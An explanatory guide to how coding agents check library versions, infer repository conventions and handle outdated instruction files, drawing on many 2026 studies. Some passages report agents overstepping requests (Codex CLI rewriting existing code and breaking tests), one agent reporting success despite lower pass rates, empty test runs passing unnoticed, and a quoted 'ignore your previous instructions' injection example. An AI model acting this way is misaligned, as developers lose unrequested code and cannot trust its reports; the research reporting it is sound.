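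### Knowing the version is only half of it

An agent can use a version number to find the right documentation, but the model may not remember what that version contains. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 29 versions of three scientific Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). It compared functions that had stayed the same across versions with functions that had been added, removed or changed. The second group made up 33% to 71% of all functions, depending on the library.

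The best of 13 models, GPT-5.4, scored 92.0 on unchanged functions and 86.4 on changed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest for the newest library versions. Stating the required version in the prompt did not improve the choice of function for any model family.

Describing what the missing function should do, without naming it, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The researchers take this as evidence for supplying documentation, but the evidence is weak because the description mainly identified which function the code needed and contained little about differences between versions.

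When models chose the wrong function, it was more often a familiar one that existed in the required version than one from another version, which was rare. Code that calls the wrong but existing function may run without errors, so nothing prompts an agent to check the documentation. Models mixed up versions more often when they had to write out all of a function's parameters, typically 6–14% of which belonged to another version. The models had no tools in this experiment, so it measures what they remember and not how well an agent would do.

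An assistant's memory is least reliable for libraries that change quickly. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 generated programs built on frameworks for language-model applications, such as LangChain and AutoGen, and found at least one import error in 84. The most common was a wrong path to something that existed. GPT-5.2, for example, imported LangChain's PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders`, but the current version keeps it in `langchain_community.document_loaders`. The 84% should not be applied to ordinary code, because the researchers chose these frameworks for how often they change and counted harmless unused imports as errors. In a second experiment, with 300 tasks and five models, a system that looked up the documentation and then checked the result reduced library errors by 38–55%.

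Older models often failed to follow documentation even when they had it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, a short note about a change to a library. Of the programs that adopted the change, 43% ran. When the models also had the full documentation, 66% did. Newer models appear to be much better at following documentation, judging by Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment with invented libraries.

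Running the code helps too. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 328 problems that each require a particular version of a Python library. The best models of mid-2025 solved 48–51% at the first attempt. When models saw the error from one sample test and tried again, GPT-4.1's score on separate hidden tests rose from 48.5% to 63.4%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 48.8% to 65.9%. These models are now several generations old, so their absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. The benefit of an error message depends less on the model's age, because the message supplies a fact about the installed version that no model can know in advance.

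### Why so few version errors appear in agents' logs

Shan and colleagues' study classed only four of its 9,595 ungrounded actions as version errors. That is fewer than the findings above would suggest, largely because of how the study categorized errors. If a library removes a function and an agent calls it, the error message reports a missing symbol. The study put missing symbols and similar errors in a separate category, which had 1,677 cases. It doesn't report how many of those came from a version difference.

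The study also started from actions that produced an error, so it would not include calls that run under the installed version but behave slightly differently. Finally, the agents were fixing existing repositories, where they could copy calls from working code, while an agent starting a new project has no such examples. The figure of four therefore doesn't justify skipping version checks.

### Checking a version, step by step

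The following procedure starts with the project's stated requirements and ends with what happens when the code runs. The example uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables called DataFrames.

For years, `append` was a common way to add rows to a DataFrame. The pandas documentation marks it as deprecated since version 1.4.0, when it still worked but developers were expected to switch to `concat`. pandas' *What's new in 2.0.0* dates that version to 3 April 2023, and Built In's *How to Fix AttributeError* explains that it removed `append`. Plenty of older code still uses `append`, so a model trained on that code may well generate it.

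Suppose the online shop has a Python script that combines the orders from two warehouses, and a developer asks an agent to add a third warehouse. The agent first considers using `orders.append(new_orders)`.

1. **Read the manifest.** This is the file in which a project lists the libraries it needs, such as `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml`. Here it contains `pandas>=1.5`, which allows any version from 1.5 upwards. The agent now knows that the project uses pandas, but `append` exists in some of the permitted versions and not in others.

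2. **Read the lockfile.** It gives the exact version as 2.2.3. Any server that installs from this file will have no `append`.

3. **Ask the environment what is installed.** The command `python -m pip show pandas` prints the version. A machine can have several copies of Python, so the agent must use the one that runs the project. On this developer's laptop the answer is 1.5.3, which doesn't match the lockfile.

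4. **Open the documentation for the required version.** A web search may lead to the page for a different one. For 2.2, the right call is `pd.concat([orders, new_orders], ignore_index=True)`, where the last part renumbers the rows.

5. **Run a small test.** The agent makes two tables with two rows each, combines them and checks that the result has four rows and the expected columns. It should do this with version 2.2.3, in a separate environment built from the lockfile.

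A single check would miss the mismatch in the third step. In terms of the formal definition, the predicate "DataFrames have an `append` method" is true on the laptop and false on the server, so code that uses `append` would pass every test on the laptop and then fail in production. The agent should tell the developer about the difference, but it shouldn't upgrade the laptop's copy without asking, because other work may depend on it.

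`concat` works in both places. In *Px pandas2*, alexcjohnson (2023) replaced `append` in another project and noted that `concat` had been available since at least version 0.13. If a call works in every version the project might use, the exact version matters much less.

Checking the documentation comes before running the test because a test can pass for a bad reason. In pandas 2.0.1, calling `append` produced an error that ended with "Did you mean: '_append'?". NeedsToKnow (2023), in *has the pandas append methods syntax changed*, followed the suggestion and got the desired result. But a leading underscore in Python marks a name as internal, so the library's developers may change or remove it without notice. An agent that only reads error messages and reruns the code could easily stop there, with a passing test and a program that may break at the next update.

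The small test is still necessary, because documentation is easy to misread. NeedsToKnow was adding a dictionary (a set of labelled values), which `append` accepted directly. `concat` does not, so the code must first convert the dictionary to a one-row DataFrame. An agent that only swapped the function names would find this out within seconds of running the code.

Some calls need fewer than five steps. If the same file already uses `concat` in the same way and its tests pass in the right environment, the agent can copy that pattern. The full procedure is most useful when a library is new to the project or changes quickly, or when two sources seem to disagree.

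### What a chat assistant without tools can do

Without a way to open files or run commands, a chat assistant cannot check whether a file, symbol or package exists, or which version of a library is installed. It can still write an answer that assumes less about the codebase. For example, if a developer asks how to combine two tables in pandas, `concat` works for nearly everyone, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about the version first.

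When the right code depends on the version, the assistant should ask only for the version. "Which version does `python -m pip show pandas` print?" is easier to answer than a general request for details of the environment. If an error has already occurred, the assistant should usually ask for the complete error message first. For questions about the project's own code, the assistant needs the relevant file or a list of the folder's contents.

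Sometimes the assistant should answer at once, for instance when the developer can fix a wrong guess in a few seconds. It should then put the assumption next to the code that depends on it, such as "This is for pandas 2.0 or later." A general warning that the code may need adjusting is much less useful because it doesn't specify what to check. If a package is unfamiliar, the assistant should say that it hasn't looked up the name in the registry and suggest finding the install command in the library's official documentation before running anything.

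## Finding a project's conventions in its code and history

A project's tests check what its code does when it runs, but they rarely check whether a change comes with a changelog entry, reuses the team's helper functions or handles errors the way the rest of the project does. A coding agent can therefore write code that passes every test but that a maintainer still rejects.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such patches. One was for Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other text. Qwen 3.5 Flash had to add a case-sensitivity setting to Jinja's `groupby` function. It changed the code, added tests and updated the function's description, and the patch passed all 171 functional checks. But Jinja's contribution guide also requires a changelog entry, which the patch lacked. The task description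 did not mention the changelog, so the agent could have learned of the rule only from the repository.

The other patch was for Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Malformed text sometimes contains surrogates, special codes that are valid only in pairs and only in one text format. Tiktoken's encoder rejects any text that contains them, so the existing code catches the error, repairs the text and tries again. DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way of encoding text in overlapping chunks. Its patch kept the repair in the old code path, as the task explicitly required, but the new path called the encoder directly, without the repair. The patch passed all 18 functional checks, but malformed text would now cause an error for anyone using chunks. This omission is more serious than a missing changelog entry, which a maintainer can add in a minute.

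### Written and unwritten conventions

Jinja's changelog rule is explicit because it is written in the contribution guide. Explicit conventions also appear in settings files for formatting tools and in the scripts that check each pull request. Tiktoken's convention that every new path must repair malformed text is implicit. Its developers never wrote that rule down, but the existing code makes the repair and a comment there explains why.

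He and colleagues call both kinds norms and define a norm as

n = (r, s, c, e)

Here *r* is the rule, *s* is the scope (the files it governs), *c* is the condition under which it applies, and *e* is an exception, if there is one. Suppose a project keeps its tests in a folder called `tests`, and its guide contains the sentence "For new tests, use pytest." The norm is then:

- *r*: use pytest
- *s*: `tests/**`, meaning everything in that folder
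- *c*: when adding new tests
- *e*: none

Without the condition, the rule would cover all existing tests as well, and an agent might rewrite hundreds of them for no reason.

A convention can also apply outside the code where the evidence for it appears. Tiktoken's repair is in one function, but it matters wherever new code calls the same encoder. An agent that reads only the file it is editing may miss a convention like this.

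### Inferring a convention from code

The researchers built RepoNorm, a system that looks for a project's conventions before any coding task begins and records them in text files for agents to consult. It extracts explicit conventions from documents and settings. For implicit ones, it forms a hypothesis and tests it, which an agent or a person could also do by hand. The researchers' main example is how Jinja treats empty input.

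Jinja's `first` function returns the first item of a list, and `random` returns a random one. Their code differs, but both return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty, and how that value behaves depends on the project's settings. This suggests the hypothesis that every function that reduces a list to a single value returns "undefined" when the list is empty.

RepoNorm then searches for counterexamples. It lists the functions in the relevant file and checks what each returns for an empty list. `last`, `min` and `max` fit the hypothesis, but `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. An agent that had stopped after two or three matching examples might have "corrected" `sum` to return "undefined" and broken templates that rely on zero.

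The final step is to narrow the convention to functions that select an item from their input: `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`. This is better than just listing the functions that fit, because it explains the exceptions. An empty list has no first or largest item, but its sum can sensibly be zero. The convention also applies to new code, so if a developer asks for a function that returns the middle item, it should return `undefined` for an empty list.

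The method guards against overconfidence in two ways. `min` and `max` share a helper function, so RepoNorm does not count their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence. It also records how many of the functions that might fall under the hypothesis it has not inspected. When that number is large, the lack of a known counterexample is much weaker evidence for a convention.

If a question remains, RepoNorm searches the project's history. In Jinja's case, it could check whether developers kept "undefined" when they reorganised the code for asynchronous templates, which can wait for slow operations without blocking other work. In an old change, they moved the asynchronous version of `first` and kept its handling of empty input. This supports the convention, but RepoNorm never accepts or rejects a convention on history alone, since old changes may reflect a practice the team has since given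 up.

### How much a list of conventions helps

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. They compiled 160 conventions that applied to these tasks and wrote automatic checks for them. If a patch for task *i* met *P*ᵢ of the applicable conventions and broke *F*ᵢ, its compliance was *P*ᵢ / (*P*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ). The overall rate is the average compliance across tasks. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for agents with no extra guidance and the second is for agents with RepoNorm's files.

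| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with all conventions | 65.6% → 72.6% | 63.9% → 68.7% | 57.6% → 63.4% |
| Contribution requirements only | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Conventions about the code's behaviour | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
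| Tasks that passed all tests and met every convention | 3.3% → 8.3% | 2.5% → 5.0% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

Overall compliance rose by 7.42–10.77% relative to the starting rate. The relative gain was 31.64–45.44% for contribution requirements, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, notes about changes, style and type labels, but the agents still missed at least half of these requirements. Their compliance with conventions about behaviour was already high and barely changed, probably because code that breaks such a convention often fails a functional test too.

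The increases in functional success were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. The increases in compliance are better established, but they depended on the kind of guidance. When agents received general documentation of the code from CodeWiki, overall compliance changed by between −2.72% and +1.31%. Such documentation may describe how Jinja works without including the rule that a change needs a changelog entry.

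RepoNorm's files were mostly accurate but far from complete. GPT-6 Astra rated 86% of 300 sampled entries correct in every detail, and when two human reviewers agreed with each other, their ratings matched the model's about 90% of the time. But the files fully covered only 35 of the 160 conventions (22%). When an automated reviewer accepted more of the doubtful candidates, full coverage rose to 53% and precision fell to 75%.

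Each set of files took about nine minutes to produce, and agents with access to them used a third more tokens. None of the three models was among the strongest of October 2026, and each model tried each task only once per condition. A stronger agent may find the contribution guide on its own, and the files would then help it less.

### Reasons recorded only in past reviews

Code shows which approach a team chose but often not which ones it rejected. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, give an example from Django, a Python framework for websites. A developer stopped a database search from returning duplicate results by adding a call to `distinct()`. The patch passed the tests, but the team later reverted it because `distinct()` did not work properly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared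 three solutions and chose `Exists()`.

The researchers gave the same issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent used `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark. The reverted patch was a warning an agent could have looked for. Before changing code with an obvious flaw, it makes sense to search the history for earlier attempts to fix it.

Yu and colleagues collected 1,787 design constraints of this kind from code reviews and linked them to 495 issues from two standard benchmarks. On the easier benchmark, agents passed the tests for 70–76% of issues. Across both, they satisfied the design constraints only 33–50% of the time. Passing the tests had almost no statistical association with satisfying the constraints (Cramér's *V* was at most 0.11, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1).

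These rates are somewhat unfair to the agents because some constraints come from reviews of the same pull request that fixed the issue, which an agent working beforehand could not have read. Language models also judged whether each patch complied, and they agreed with human experts in about 81% of cases. But missing information explains only part of the violations. When the researchers gave agents the relevant constraints, the violation rate fell by at most 6.35 percentage points and stayed above 30%. The models were from 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

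Another common mistake is to write new code for something the project already has, which tends to make the patch longer than necessary. *Learning to Commit* (2026) measures this excess as (*a* − *d*) / *d*, where *a* is the size of the agent's patch and *d* is the size of the patch the project's developers wrote. An agent that writes 150 lines where the developers needed 100 scores 0.5. In ordinary work the agent has no finished patch to compare with, but if a small request seems to need a lot of new code, it should search again for an existing helper.

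### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

Few rejections of coding agents' pull requests are clearly about conventions. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (January 2026), Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Projects had merged 71% of them, and the researchers reported the main reason for rejection in a sample of 562.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
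|---|---|
| Nobody engaged with it before it closed | 228 |
| Other work already covered the change | 142 |
| The build or the tests failed | 99 |
| The code was incorrect or incomplete | 34 |
| The project did not want the feature | 24 |
| It contained only set-up or trial changes | 13 |
| The agent did not follow a reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| The description misunderstood the task | 7 |
| A licence or ownership requirement was not met | 4 |
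| It targeted the wrong branch (line of development) | 2 |

Only the six pull requests in the last two rows are plainly convention failures, about 1% of the sample. The true number is probably higher. Many projects' automatic checks enforce formatting rules, so some of the 99 failures may have been about style. One maintainer's objection is counted under unwanted features, but that maintainer wanted smaller pull requests. Nobody knows what reviewers would have said about the 228 ignored pull requests if they had reviewed them properly.

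Following the project's style would not prevent duplicate pull requests. An agent can look for duplicates by searching the open and recently merged pull requests before it starts. This takes little effort, though it would not have prevented all 142 cases, because in some of them a team had deliberately combined several pull requests into one.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, February 2026) compares 545 rejected pull requests from the same five agents with 109 from people. Nobody had given a reason in 67.9% of all cases. Reviewers called 1.5% of the agents' requests too large and none of the people's. They objected to poor design in five of the agents' requests (0.9%) and six of the people's (5.5%), but these counts are too small to show that agents design better. In two cases, the agent had lacked private data or a file in another repository.

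The two studies are not independent evidence, because both drew on the same public collection of pull requests from January to August 2025. Agents have improved since then. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests it receives now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (November 2026), he writes that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year.

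Maintainers have also become warier. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests maintainers marked as low-quality AI output peaked in May 2026. Maintainers stated no reason for most of them. The reasons they did give ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me", an objection that an agent cannot fix by reading the repository more carefully.

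*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. They wanted a limited change, a rationale based on the project, checks beyond the automatic ones, and a person who would take responsibility for the code after the merge. They did not consider AI authorship alone a sufficient reason to reject a change. These are survey answers, and a tired maintainer with many open requests may behave differently.

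### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

Studies of real pull requests do not separate the quality of the code from unrelated problems such as duplicates and absent reviewers. Showing maintainers patches that already pass a benchmark's tests is more direct. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with four maintainers of three Python projects and 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

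The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. On this scale, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than their automatic test scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

Their objections included poor style and departures from the project's standards, but also damage to other code and failure to fix the reported problem, so the 24 points reflect more than broken conventions. The agents also could not revise their work after a review, as a human contributor normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

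Newer evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects write its tasks and decide which faults would stop them from merging a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, the model sent the first line through the function and the rest directly to standard error. Users would see the same text, but the patch failed the maintainer's criteria because a later change to where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output would separate the first line of these warnings from the rest.

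In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The same models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks. Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs. The Tiktoken patch lacked this kind of thoroughness because it repaired one path but not the other.

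The share of patches that maintainers would accept is at least as high as the 45.5% score, because a patch with any disqualifying fault scores zero and an acceptable one can still lose points for lesser flaws. The disqualifying faults include ordinary bugs, and Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, even the best models of late 2026 often fall short of what maintainers want on difficult tasks.

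### What the code and its history cannot settle

Counting examples works when a project is consistent. Suppose six of the online shop's exports use a shared CSV helper and six call the CSV library directly. Each pattern has six counterexamples. Narrowing the scope helps only if something separates the two groups, for example if the helper is used wherever files contain customers' details. If nothing does, the project has no convention on this point. An agent can copy the export nearest to the orders page and mention in the pull request that both patterns exist.

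A half-finished migration is more dangerous, because counting examples gives an answer, but the wrong one. If forty pages use an old date function and five use its replacement, the more common function is the one the team is phasing out. The history often reveals the migration. The five pages may be the newest, or recent changes may all replace the old function with the new one. But an abandoned experiment can leave the same traces. If the last such change was eight months ago, the team may have run out of time or decided against the new function. A commit message or an old review might explain which, and otherwise only the team knows.

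Sometimes a team dislikes a habit that its code follows everywhere. Every function might catch all errors and carry on silently, even though the developers agreed last week to stop doing this. A search would find no counterexamples because nobody has written the better version yet. RepoNorm partly allows for this by labelling conventions found only in code as "observed" and those the project demands as "required". An agent should keep the same distinction when it describes its choice. If it has only checked the other exports, it can say that they do it this way, but saying that the team wants it this way would be an assumption.

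When evidence about a candidate convention conflicts, RepoNorm marks the convention for review and leaves it out of the files that agents receive by default. A developer can then accept or reject it and record the decision in the project's instruction file.

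## Using instruction files, and noticing when they are out of date

A team that wants coding agents to add changelog entries can say so in its instruction file, so that no agent has to work it out from old pull requests. But if the project changes and nobody updates the file, every new session starts with wrong information about the code.

### What teams write, and how it reaches the model

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) collected 621 versions of instruction files from 268 repositories. A language model extracted 8,726 explicit instructions that an agent could act on. Of these, 42.8% were about how to write the code, 14.1% about testing, 10.9% about documentation, 8.8% about building and running the program, and only 1.4% about security. Many files also describe the project. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026),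 eight of the 12 repositories studied had a developer-written file that included an overview of the codebase.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, the same kind that carries the developer's requests. It comes right after the system prompt, which holds the vendor's instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, report that Claude Code introduces the file with a notice that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, also puts AGENTS.md in a user message and labels it as instructions, but without the emphasis.

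Unlike instruction files, code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file, and it arrives as tool output, like the results of a test run or a web search.

An agent can seem to ignore its instruction file because of how the file is loaded. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md but not AGENTS.md, so a project that has only AGENTS.md needs a short CLAUDE.md that imports it. According to Anthropic's support page, an edit made during a session normally takes effect only in the next session, unless the developer compacts the conversation or opens the file through a command.

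### Do the files help agents finish tasks?

In February 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from the 12 repositories. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each worked without an instruction file and with a model-generated one. On the new tasks, each also worked with the developers' own file.

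Compared with having no file, generated files lowered success rates by an average of 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developers' files raised them by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant (*p* = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). The files had a clearer effect on the length and cost of runs. Generated files added two to four steps per task and made runs 20–23% more expensive, and developers' files added about three steps.

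The agents did act on the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python libraries, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But the overviews did not help them reach the relevant code sooner, presumably because an agent can find it with a few searches.

The study's design may hide a benefit of instruction files, because a language model had rewritten the 138 new task descriptions into detailed specifications. These left less for an instruction file to add than an ordinary short request would.

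Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result in July with 288 runs on three Python projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed the hidden tests in 53.3% of runs without any instruction file, 55.6% with the full AGENTS.md, and 55.6% when it could instead look up separate topic pages. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed in 58.8%, 56.9%, and 52.9% of runs, respectively.

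Khatri used only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. His simulation found that this design would detect a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take at least 120 tasks. The failed attempts are more informative. In one, the agent had already learned the right rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. Several others came from design mistakes or faulty reasoning about types, which a page of project rules would be unlikely to prevent.

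Khatri did find one useful line, a warning in the opshin project's file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per run, compared with 3.67 without it, and finished about a quarter sooner. This comes from only five tasks and could be chance, but it makes sense because an agent can't see how slow a test suite is until it runs the tests.

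That may also help explain why studies have found different effects on cost. Voria and colleagues cite earlier work by Jai Lal Lulla and colleagues that linked AGENTS.md files to 28.6% shorter running times, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. A file can save time by steering agents away from a slow command, but it will use more time if it adds checks and background reading.

An instruction file can also harm one agent even when its average effect is near zero. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave the same rules file to four agents in November. One agent added a requirement, lost a third of its hidden-test pass rate and still reported success. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points.

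### Why compliance can improve when success does not

These studies counted a task as solved when its tests passed, so obeying a rule about changelog entries didn't improve an agent's score. Their results are therefore consistent with RepoNorm's modest gains in compliance. Instruction files can be worth having because they help reviewers, even if they don't make agents better at programming.

It is less clear how reliably agents follow instructions. In November 2026, Voria and colleagues turned instructions into automatic checks and ran them on real commits (saved changes) made by Claude Code, Copilot and Codex. Average compliance across the 2,053 instructions they could measure was 59.8%. For 54.4% of the instructions, agents complied in every relevant commit, and for 37.3% they complied in none. Compliance was higher for rules about building and running the program (69.9%) than for rules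 about the development process (34.0%).

The split between "always" and "never" is probably less sharp than it looks. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had only one, so those could only score 0% or 100%. In a sample of the automatic checks, only 71% tested what the instruction required. The study also did not test agents without the file, so they might have done some of what it required anyway.

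*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) looks at quality over a longer period. Teams that adopted coding agents worked faster whether or not they had written instructions for them, but almost all of the loss in quality occurred in repositories without instruction files. Careful teams are more likely both to write instructions and to protect quality in other ways, so this doesn't establish that the files prevented the loss.

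### How files go out of date

According to Xu and Wu, the same study found that teams never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories after first committing them. Some of these files may still be accurate, but code rarely goes long without changing. Even OpenAI's Codex CLI repository had an AGENTS.md that, for 24 days, included an instruction to update a deleted document.

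Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for names in instruction files that had existed in the code when a team first committed the file but had since disappeared. Their checker flagged at least one such name in 82 of 356 repositories (23.0%), but only 1.27% of individual references. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names by hand and found that 32 were out of date. The checker also missed names that developers added to the file later, so the true share of repositories with outdated names could be higher or lower.

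When an instruction file names something that no longer exists, an agent usually finds out by trying to use it, but the failure is not always clear. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave Claude Code, with Sonnet and Haiku models, a documented test command pointing to a folder that no longer existed. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one such command ran no tests, but the shell reported success because the agents had shortened the output with another command. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the fix was one of these empty test runs. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but with extra work.

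An outdated convention causes no such error. If the file requires `print()` but every module now uses `logging`, Python's standard system for recording messages, new code that uses `print()` still runs.

### The stale-file experiment

In October 2026, Xu and Wu tested what agents do in this situation. They wrote 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules that passed their tests. Every project came with an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The file required one set of conventions, and the code consistently used another. Each feature involved four or five choices between the two, drawn from 16 kinds, such as how to report messages or store amounts of money. For each kind, the file required one option in some projects and the other option in the rest, so a model's general preference for `logging`, for example, could not decide the overall result.

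Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol completed each project twice, then twice more with one sentence added to the user-level instruction file, which applies to all of a developer's projects. The added sentence told the agent that if documentation and code disagree, it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and point out each inconsistency in its final reply. There were 320 runs in total.

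Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

| Measure | Claude Code, without → with the sentence | Codex CLI, without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 → 80 of 80 | 2 → 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 → 0 of 80 | 20 → 0 of 80 |
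| Runs that passed all tests | 100% → 100% | 78.8% → 100% |

Claude Code noticed the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in most of its choices. In one reply it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the modules were wrong rather than the file.

Codex CLI usually followed the file without comment, but in 20 runs it also rewrote the existing code to match it. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. In a project called kanbanlite, the agent replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with plain text constants, so the project's original tests could no longer import `Column`.

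Tests failed in 17 of the 20 rewrites. Xu and Wu had restored the original test files before running them, so even a consistent rewrite of both code and tests would have failed. This standard is still fair, because the developer had asked only for a new feature and other programs might depend on the old names.

### Does the ranking of instructions explain it?

Xu and Wu argue that agents follow the outdated rule over the current code because the rule arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Companies train models to rank instructions by source, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" cannot take over an agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out such a chain of command, and Xu and Wu note that it gives tool output no authority of its own.

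They predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence placed among the instructions would reverse the outcome. Both predictions held, but neither is a strong test of the explanation that agents rank their sources. A model with no such ranking might still follow the file because "Use print()" is an explicit request, while a line of code that calls `logger.info` is only an example of a practice. It would obey the extra sentence for the same reason.

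In an earlier experiment, from August 2026, Mohammadi and colleagues wrote ten rules in a file called STYLE.md and had existing code contradict some of them. Agents followed the written rule on every contested decision in all 39 trials, which covered three models in one harness and also a second harness. Harnesses don't normally load STYLE.md by themselves, so it presumably reached the model as tool output, like the code. If so, the way it reached the model can't by itself explain why agents followed it over the code. The tasks did tell the agents to read the file, which may have led them to treat its rules as instructions.

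Mohammadi and colleagues left open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading was responsible. Xu and Wu present their results as an answer, but they did not vary the three factors separately. A better test would keep the rule's wording the same and change only how the agent receives it. In one version the harness would load the rule as an instruction, and in the other the agent would come across it in an ordinary file that nobody had mentioned. If agents followed the rule much less in the second version, the ranking would be a good explanation.

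The ranking also doesn't predict that a rule's subject would matter, yet Claude Code followed the outdated file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration. Perhaps a rule's effect on the program also influences the model's choices. For now, the ranking is a plausible part of the explanation, and the practical finding that one sentence changes the outcome doesn't depend on it.

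### When the file is right and the code is old

In Xu and Wu's projects, the instruction file was always the outdated source, but the code can be outdated instead. Suppose the online shop's team decided last month to store money in whole cents, because decimal arithmetic can introduce rounding errors. They put the rule in AGENTS.md and plan to convert the old pages gradually. Most of the code still contradicts the file, so an agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would write more of the code the team is trying to remove.

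The two situations may look the same to an agent. Xu and Wu's projects contained modules, tests, an instruction file and a request, but apparently no history showing when the rule was written. The agents' choices therefore show which source they preferred, but don't show that they misjudged evidence about which was current.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which STYLE.md required the better practice, such as using whole cents, and the code did the opposite. In those trials, following the file produced better code. Nobody has tested the extra sentence under these conditions, but if it worked as well as it did in Xu and Wu's projects, it would have made the results worse.

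Deleting the file is also only a partial solution. In a second comparison, with ten trials per condition, agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard and the code both favoured it, in 0% when the standard required the worse form, and in 33% when there was no standard and only the code showed the better form. An outdated standard was worse than none, but existing code alone had a fairly weak influence.

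An agent can often tell the two cases apart by looking at the project's history and settings.

| Where to look | Suggests that the file is out of date | Suggests that the code is old |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of changes | The code moved to another convention after the last edit to the rule | Someone added the rule after most of the code |
| Newest modules | They break the rule | They follow it |
| Automatic style checks | They reject what the rule requires | They enforce the rule and exempt older files |
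| Neighbouring lines in the file | They name deleted folders or functions | They are still accurate |
| The pull request behind the change | It replaced the old convention throughout the code | It introduced a standard for future work |

In the shop, `git blame AGENTS.md` would show when someone last edited the line about cents, and the matching pull request might give the reason. The date alone can mislead, because reformatting the file gives every line a new date, and a file that a model generated yesterday may contain rules that nobody on the team chose. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists unreviewed generated files and contradictory instructions among the common mistakes.

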